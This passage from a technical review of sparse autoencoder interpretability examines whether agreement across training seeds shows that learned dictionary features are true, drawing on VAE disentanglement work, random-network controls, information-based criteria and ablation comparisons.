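*SynthSAEBench* also contains such a case. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations between features, explained variance rose, but individual SAE units became slightly worse at detecting individual true features. They attribute this to SAEs mixing correlated features in one unit. Training SAEs from a few seeds at each correlation strength would show whether agreement falls along with detection or rises misleadingly, as explained variance did.

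### The same argument for disentangled representations

Researchers tested a very similar criterion on variational autoencoders (VAEs) before anyone applied it to sparse dictionaries. A VAE compresses an input, such as an image, into a small number of latent variables and reconstructs the input from them. It is disentangled if each latent variable controls one factor of the data, such as an object's size or position. As with SAEs, the results depend on settings and seeds, and the true factors are unknown for most data.

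Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) proposed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR) in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. UDR ranks models by how much they resemble other runs.

1. Train a set of models, usually 5 to 50, with the same settings and different starting weights.
2. Compare the representations of every pair, ignoring the order and sign of the latent variables.
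3. Give each model the median of its comparisons with the others.
4. Repeat for other settings and choose those with the highest scores.

*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) assumes that disentangled representations resemble each other because there is a single plausible process that generated the data, and that entangled ones differ because networks tend to converge to different representations. The agreement criterion rests on the same two assumptions.

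Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models from six classes, a much larger test than any for SAEs, and report that it performed comparably to existing measures that use the true factors. Agreement between seeds was therefore a good guide to how well these models had separated the known factors. UDR's ranking also correlated well with performance on later tasks in two domains.

This success is surprising in light of a theorem that Locatello and colleagues published in 2019. They proved that without further assumptions about the models or the data, no unsupervised method can identify independent factors. Two Gaussian factors show why. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, so are

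$$\frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

A decoder can undo the mixing, so both pairs of latent variables fit the data equally well. The same symmetry hides the individual features in the 100-cluster data. Sparse dictionaries normally don't have this symmetry because a rotation turns a vector with few non-zero entries into one with many.

Rolinek and colleagues explained in 2019 why VAEs often separate factors anyway, and UDR builds on their account. A typical VAE adds noise to each latent variable independently. This choice, which people had made for convenience, favours latent variables whose effects on the output are perpendicular. A linear decoder makes the preference easy to calculate. Let $w_j$ be the change in the output per unit of latent variable $j$, and let the output noise have variance 1. With the best amount of noise for each variable,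 the part of the loss that depends on how the VAE rotates its latent variables is

$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_j \ln\left(1 + \lVert w_j \rVert^2\right).$$

Suppose two true factors have perpendicular effects of lengths 3 and 1. If each latent variable represents one factor, this part of the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\ln 10 + \ln 2) = 1.50$. If the latent variables are the sum and difference above, both effects have a squared length of 5, and the loss is $\ln 6 = 1.79$. Every run that minimises the loss will therefore separate the factors. Runs that agree are also correct here because the noise happens to give the correct answer a lower loss.

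Now suppose that both effects have length 2 and are 60 degrees apart. Separating the factors gives $\ln 5 = 1.61$. Their sum and difference have perpendicular effects with squared lengths of 6 and 2. Learning these instead gives the lower value $\frac{1}{2}(\ln 7 + \ln 3) = 1.52$, so every successful run now learns the sum and the difference. The runs agree perfectly, but every latent variable mixes both factors equally.

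If instead the two effects are perpendicular and equally long, all rotations have the same loss. Seeds may then disagree even though both factors are real, much as the SAEs did with features in a plane. So UDR identifies the settings at which the VAE's built-in preference determines the result, and the large test suggests that this preference mostly matched the labelled factors on its datasets. That result is no reason to expect the same on data whose factors have overlapping effects.

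*Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) still describes choosing VAEs without labels as an open problem. It cites Locatello and colleagues for the finding that existing measures vary widely even between models with the same settings and data.

The table collects the comparisons from these studies.

| Study and case | Agreement | Recovery | Did they move together? |
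|---|---|---|---|
| *Position*, TopK, correct size | about 0.97 | 0.97 | Yes |
| *Position*, L1 penalty, correct size | similar to recovery | 0.63 | Yes, but both near chance |
| *Position*, dictionary twice too large | 0.77 | 0.95 | No, only agreement was low |
| *Position*, from 1 to 100 clusters | 0.62 to 0.67 | unchanged at about 0.74 | No, only agreement rose |
| Marks and colleagues, single elements | varied | varied | Partly, with a correlation of 0.625 |
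| Gerasimov and colleagues, general features | nearly always recurred | nearly perfect | Yes |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, features in a plane | recurred about 25% of the time | poor | Yes, though the features were real |
| Korznikov and colleagues, toy data | not measured | from almost none to 99.9% | Unknown |
| Duan and colleagues, VAEs | UDR score | measures based on known factors | Largely |

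## Telling shared bias from shared truth

Training runs that differ only in their random seed can make the same errors. One remedy is to compare dictionaries from methods that have less in common.

### Changing more than the seed

This idea is older than sparse dictionaries. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins argued that every model in population biology simplifies, so biologists should study a problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If the models all give the same result, that result probably does not depend on the details of any one model.

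The philosopher William Wimsatt, who called such results robust, warned in 1981 that they can seem independent when they are not. His example was group selection, the idea that natural selection can favour traits because they benefit whole groups. About a dozen mathematical models had implied that it would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that were all unfavourable to group selection. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober went further in 1993, arguing that agreement between models establishes a result only if we know that one of the models is true. Otherwise the result may come from something the models have in common.

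For dictionaries, the objection can be put in numbers. Suppose comparisons across many seeds have removed all the accidental errors, so that only true features and systematic errors remain. Let $q$ be the share of these true features that a second method also finds, and $c$ the share of the systematic errors that it repeats. A match in the second method then multiplies the odds that an element is true by

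$$\frac{q}{c}.$$

In the earlier example, half of all elements were true and a fifth of the false ones were systematic, so agreement across many seeds raised the probability that an element was true to 0.83. A match with a second method that finds 80% of the true features ($q = 0.8$) and repeats 40% of the systematic errors ($c = 0.4$) would raise it to 0.91. But if the second method finds half of the true features and repeats half of the errors, a match adds no evidence, however different the two methods look.

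Very different methods can make the same error. Suppose again that every input is either the parent $f_1$ or the sum $f_1 + f_2$ of parent and child. K-means has no encoder or L1 penalty, but with two centres it places one exactly on each of these inputs. The centres' directions are $f_1$ and the halfway direction $g$, the same false dictionary that an L1 penalty favours. A TopK SAE with two active units would be a better comparison. Many pairs of elements reconstruct both inputs perfectly with two active units, so runs with different seeds could find different pairs. The comparison would suggest that $g$ came from the penalty, although nothing in the TopK training would favour $f_2$ either.

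*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats K-means, principal component analysis and SAEs as ways to approximate activations by a product of codes and a dictionary, under different constraints. All SAE variants also assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few directions, so comparing them with one another cannot test this assumption. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* discusses features that may violate it, such as the orientation of a curve in an image. The possible orientations form a circle, and researchers had found about ten neurons in a vision network that each respond to a range of them. If some orientations were more common than others, different SAEs might all divide the circle at the same places, even though the network has no separate features there.

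Training a second SAE on different data can help if the correlations also differ, but a new sample from the same source has the same correlations. Data in which a suspected correlation is weaker would be more informative. In the toy experiments on absorption, the angle between the learned child direction and the true one fell from about 38 to about 18 degrees once the child sometimes occurred without its parent. If both learned directions lie in the plane of parent and child, they are about 20 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of about 0.94. A cutoff of 0.9 would count them as a match and miss the change in direction, which is the evidence that something is wrong.

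### Networks that have learned nothing

Another approach is to run the whole procedure on models where there should be nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. In one version, they redrew every weight matrix from a Gaussian distribution with the original mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent words and word pieces at the input. They also used the models' actual weights from before training.

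In many settings, the SAEs scored about as well on the random networks as on the trained ones, both on reconstruction and on how well automated explanations predicted the elements' activations. The gap in explanation scores was clearer for the smallest models than for the largest.

Dictionary elements from random networks usually responded to one or a few tokens, whereas those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. For example, one element from a random network responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

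Heap and colleagues trained SAEs from five seeds on the smallest model, but only to estimate the uncertainty of their other scores. They did not measure agreement between runs. Comparing the dictionaries across seeds would have shown how much agreement arises when the language model has learned nothing.

Even high agreement there would not necessarily be a sign of shared bias. Suppose the token embeddings are sparse sums of feature directions, $x = Fs$. A layer with random weights $W$ turns them into

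$$Wx = (WF)s,$$

which has the same sparse code $s$ and new directions, the columns of $WF$. Those directions did generate the activations, so they are true features in the sense used here, although the network learned none of them. Two SAEs that agree on the "Stark" element may both be right about the data. A random network can therefore tell a researcher whether a feature depends on the network's training, which is a different question from whether the dictionary is correct.

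A better control removes the sparse structure as well. Heap and colleagues also fed a trained model a fresh Gaussian vector for every occurrence of every token, so that no token had a consistent embedding. Explanation scores fell to near chance, and the SAEs often explained far less of the variance. But a network may add some apparent structure of its own. In a toy experiment, they passed Gaussian noise through a small random network with one hidden layer, and SAEs could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as when the input was a sparse sum of known features.

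One way to test for shared bias is to train the dictionaries on noise instead of activations. If the noise has equal variance in every direction, rotating a dictionary doesn't change how well it fits, so runs should agree only at the chance level. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and this alone could lead runs to similar elements. The noise should therefore have the same covariance as the activations.

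Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on such noise and matched their elements with those of SAEs trained on the activations of two image models. Li then removed the elements of 5,120 matched pairs from the network, and the two removals had nearly the same effect in only one pair. This is good evidence that the real activations have structure beyond their covariance. It does not provide a baseline for agreement between two noise dictionaries, because Li always paired a noise dictionary with a real one. If two noise dictionaries shared 10% of their elements, for example, covariance alone could account for a good part of the 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M.

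Shuffling each unit's activations across inputs is another common way to destroy structure, but some can remain. If each unit is rarely active, the shuffled data are sparse sums of the unit axes, and every run may correctly learn those axes.

None of these controls would reveal absorption, because it requires a parent feature and a child feature, and noise has neither. Low agreement on noise would rule out errors that the procedure produces on almost any data, but not errors that depend on how real features occur together.

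### Measuring information instead of agreement

A criterion that needs only one run does not rely on agreement between runs as evidence that features are correct. Anthropic proposed defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations". The factorisation is $A \approx SD$, where $A$ holds the activations, each row of $S$ holds the activations of the dictionary elements on one input, and each row of $D$ is an element. Simplicity is measured by total information, the number of bits needed to write down both $S$ and $D$.

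To calculate it, the Anthropic team sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins. An entry in a bin that holds a share $p$ of all entries costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, and the total is

$$I = -\sum_{i,j} \log_2 p_S(S_{ij}) - \sum_{j,k} \log_2 p_D(D_{jk}).$$

Common values take fewer bits to encode than rare ones, so a matrix of mostly zeros needs few bits per entry. A larger dictionary adds entries to both matrices, but it may also make the code sparser.

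In the 2022 toy data, recording which entries are nonzero takes about 41 bits per input, for example, with 512 elements and five active. With 1,024 elements and still only five active, it takes 46 bits, so the useless elements add five bits to every input without reducing the error. A dictionary that is too small has fewer entries to encode, but it reconstructs the data less accurately or needs more active elements.

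The team tested the idea on sparse vectors randomly projected into 32 dimensions. It used a classical dictionary-learning method instead of an SAE, varied the dictionary size and the L1 coefficient, and plotted squared error against total information. The curve reversed direction, or "bounced", where the dictionary size equalled the true number of features. Dictionaries of this size had the best trade-offs between error and information and the best MMCS with the true features.

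On this data the measure found the right size, which agreement with larger dictionaries often fails to do. However, like the SAE, it favors sparse codes. Suppose the parent is active in 5% of inputs and the child in a fifth of those, all with strength 1. The true dictionary represents an input that contains both with two non-zero entries, while the false, absorbed dictionary needs only one. If we ignore the bits needed to describe $D$, which are few per input when there are many inputs, the codes take 0.39 bits per input with the true dictionary and 0.37 with the false one. If the parent is instead active in 25% of inputs, the order reverses, with 1.22 bits for the true dictionary and 1.27 for the false one. So the measure can correct the L1 penalty's mistake when features are frequent, but it makes the same mistake when they are rare, as researchers usually assume they are in language models.

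Total information may also fail to separate dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. For example, the four SAE designs that Korznikov and colleagues compared on toy data would probably have had similar total information, although they differed widely in how well they recovered the true features.

Anthropic asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results shared by a colleague at a lab meeting, and expected the exact formula to change. The note reports no bounce on real activations, though the team thought finding one would be significant evidence for "real features". The team had found sparse factorisations of real activations that suggested simple hypotheses, but was not persuaded that these factorisations were more than a convenient way of looking at the model.

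### Comparing what elements do

Two elements can point the same way and still respond to different inputs. Li tested this directly by removing one element's contribution from a layer of an image model, running the later layers, and recording the change in the output. This is called an ablation. He then ablated the matching element from another seed's SAE and compared the two changes. If $\delta$ is the first change and $\delta'$ the second, the error is

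$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

summed over a set of images that neither SAE had seen in training. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first.

For each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs, sampled 128 elements from each, and compared each sampled element with its match in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting. A match was strong if the encoder directions and the decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

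| | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong matches | 512 | 1,338 | 2,016 |
| Pairs that pass | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Share of all pairs that pass | 12% | 41% | 70% |

Every pair that passed was a strong match, but 208 of the 512 strong matches in the first setting failed. Counting strong matches would have overstated how many elements have the same function in both dictionaries. No pair passed in a control with random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained elements.

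In another check, Li copied an SAE and swapped the encoder weights among its units. This left the decoder directions unchanged, so the copy perfectly matched the original by MMCS, but none of the 640 sampled pairs passed.

A cheaper test compares what the two elements add at the edited layer. Let $c$ be the cosine of their decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine of their activations across inputs, and $r$ the ratio of the sizes of those activations. The error at that layer is

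$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

With equally strong activations, $r = 1$, a pair passes the 0.25 threshold only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.875. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.9 therefore needs an activation cosine of at least about 0.97. This rule gave the wrong prediction for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. The two features in one pair looked alike at the layer but still differed at the output on new images, so the rule takes less compute than the ablation but does not fully replace it.

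Both tests set a stricter standard for agreement, but a false element can still pass them. If two SAEs have absorbed the same parent into the same child, the two elements respond to the same inputs and add the same vector, so removing either changes the output in the same way. A high pass rate is evidence that the runs learned the same thing.

To test whether a unit that matches one in another run represents a true feature, a researcher needs a prediction that does not come from that other run. In one SAE, the unit for "short" had absorbed the information that the word starts with S. If the unit represented only what its label implies, ablating it would leave the language model able to name the first letter of "short" from other evidence in the layer. If the model loses that ability, the unit contains more than its label implies. This test works only where the researcher already knows which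 properties should be separate.

### Methods that make dictionaries agree

Other researchers have tried to increase agreement by changing how they train SAEs, but higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better recovery of the true features. If every run froze its decoder at the same random directions, agreement would be 1 from the start and recovery would stay at chance. A training constraint improves recovery only if it rules out more wrong dictionaries than right ones.

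Fel and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the image model DINOv2 and found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5 between matched elements from different seeds. Changing 5% or 10% of the data gave a similar result. Their archetypal SAE requires every dictionary element to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights. In practice, it uses K-means centres in place of the data points, and a relaxed version lets each element move a limited distance from such an average. They report that the constraint made dictionaries much more stable, and that the relaxed version reconstructed the data as well as ordinary SAEs.

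Whether the constraint helps recovery depends on the data. If the reference points are $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, their weighted averages point in directions between the parent $f_1$ and $g$. The constraint then allows the false element $g$ but excludes the true child $f_2$, unless the relaxation lets an element move by the parent's full strength.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that even the gain in stability came from how the decoders were initialised. In Fel and colleagues' experiments, every archetypal SAE started from the same K-means centres, and so with an identical decoder, while the ordinary SAEs started from different random directions. Brzozowski and Chung separated the effect of initialisation from that of the archetypal method on DINOv2 and Pythia-160M. The table gives the average cosine distance between matched elements, where lower means better agreement,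 and $R^2$, which measures reconstruction quality.

| SAE and starting directions | Distance, DINOv2 | $R^2$, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia | $R^2$, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, K-means | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, K-means | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

Ordinary SAEs with the shared start agreed best, and they also reconstructed the data better than archetypal ones. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia, the distance between the dictionaries fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training. For ordinary SAEs it fell to about 0.17. The archetypal constraint was meant to help dictionaries converge, but it slowed them here. Brzozowski and Chung tested one class of images and one layer of one language model, without varying the settings, so the constraint may still help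 elsewhere.

They also found that the average activation vector can inflate cosines. This vector is often large, and K-means centres inherit it. On Pythia, pairs of centres had an average cosine of 0.36 before they subtracted the vector and about zero afterwards. For 4,096 elements in 768 dimensions, the chance level of MMCS is about 0.13. It would be about 0.45 if all elements shared enough of the average vector to raise their average cosine to 0.36. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised their data, which would remove the average, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

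One recommended check is to plot the distance between runs throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, a shared starting point can't explain the runs' agreement. Proponents of this check regard such convergence as evidence that the data constrain the dictionary, but it could equally come from an objective that favours a false dictionary.

Fel and colleagues introduced two tests that do not depend on agreement. One checks whether a dictionary contains the directions an image classifier uses, and the other checks whether it can separate the parts of artificially mixed images. They report that relaxed archetypal SAEs produced more structured dictionaries across their evaluations. Those results are better evidence for the method than its stability is, and Brzozowski and Chung did not re-examine them.

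Penalizing large weights raises agreement in a different way. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The percentage of live elements with strict matches across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also killed about 90% of the elements, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 alive with 40 active units. The number of matched elements therefore rose much less than the percentage did, from at most about 330 to about 590.

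The paper suggests that much of the benefit may come from choosing a smaller dictionary, but leaves a comparison with an ordinary SAE of about 1,500 elements to future work. That comparison matters because small dictionaries often agree well while leaving features out. The paper also includes no test against known features.

It does test steering, in which researchers add an element's direction to the activations and check whether the generated text changes as the element's explanation predicts. The success rate was 6.3% for the ordinary SAE and 13.0% for the penalised one. However, only 185 of the 300 elements sampled from the penalised SAE had a valid explanation, compared with all 300 from the ordinary one, and the 13.0% excludes the other 115. Counting those as failures lowers the penalised SAE's rate to 8.0%.

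Marks and colleagues, who penalised disagreement between SAEs during training, are the exception. They tested whether this improved recovery of known features in toy data, and it did. On GPT-2 they trained five SAEs together, with 6 to 30 active units. Reconstruction error fell for the three sparsest, from 0.00160 to 0.00132 in the best case, and rose slightly for the other two. GPT-2 predicted text somewhat better from all five SAEs' reconstructions than from those of SAEs trained separately.

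No feature in their toy data depended on a particular parent. With such a dependency, the penalty on disagreement could do harm. If one SAE has learned the true child $f_2$ and the other has learned $g$, the penalty pulls the two elements together without favouring either. The rest of the loss then determines where they converge, which under an L1 penalty is likely to be $g$.
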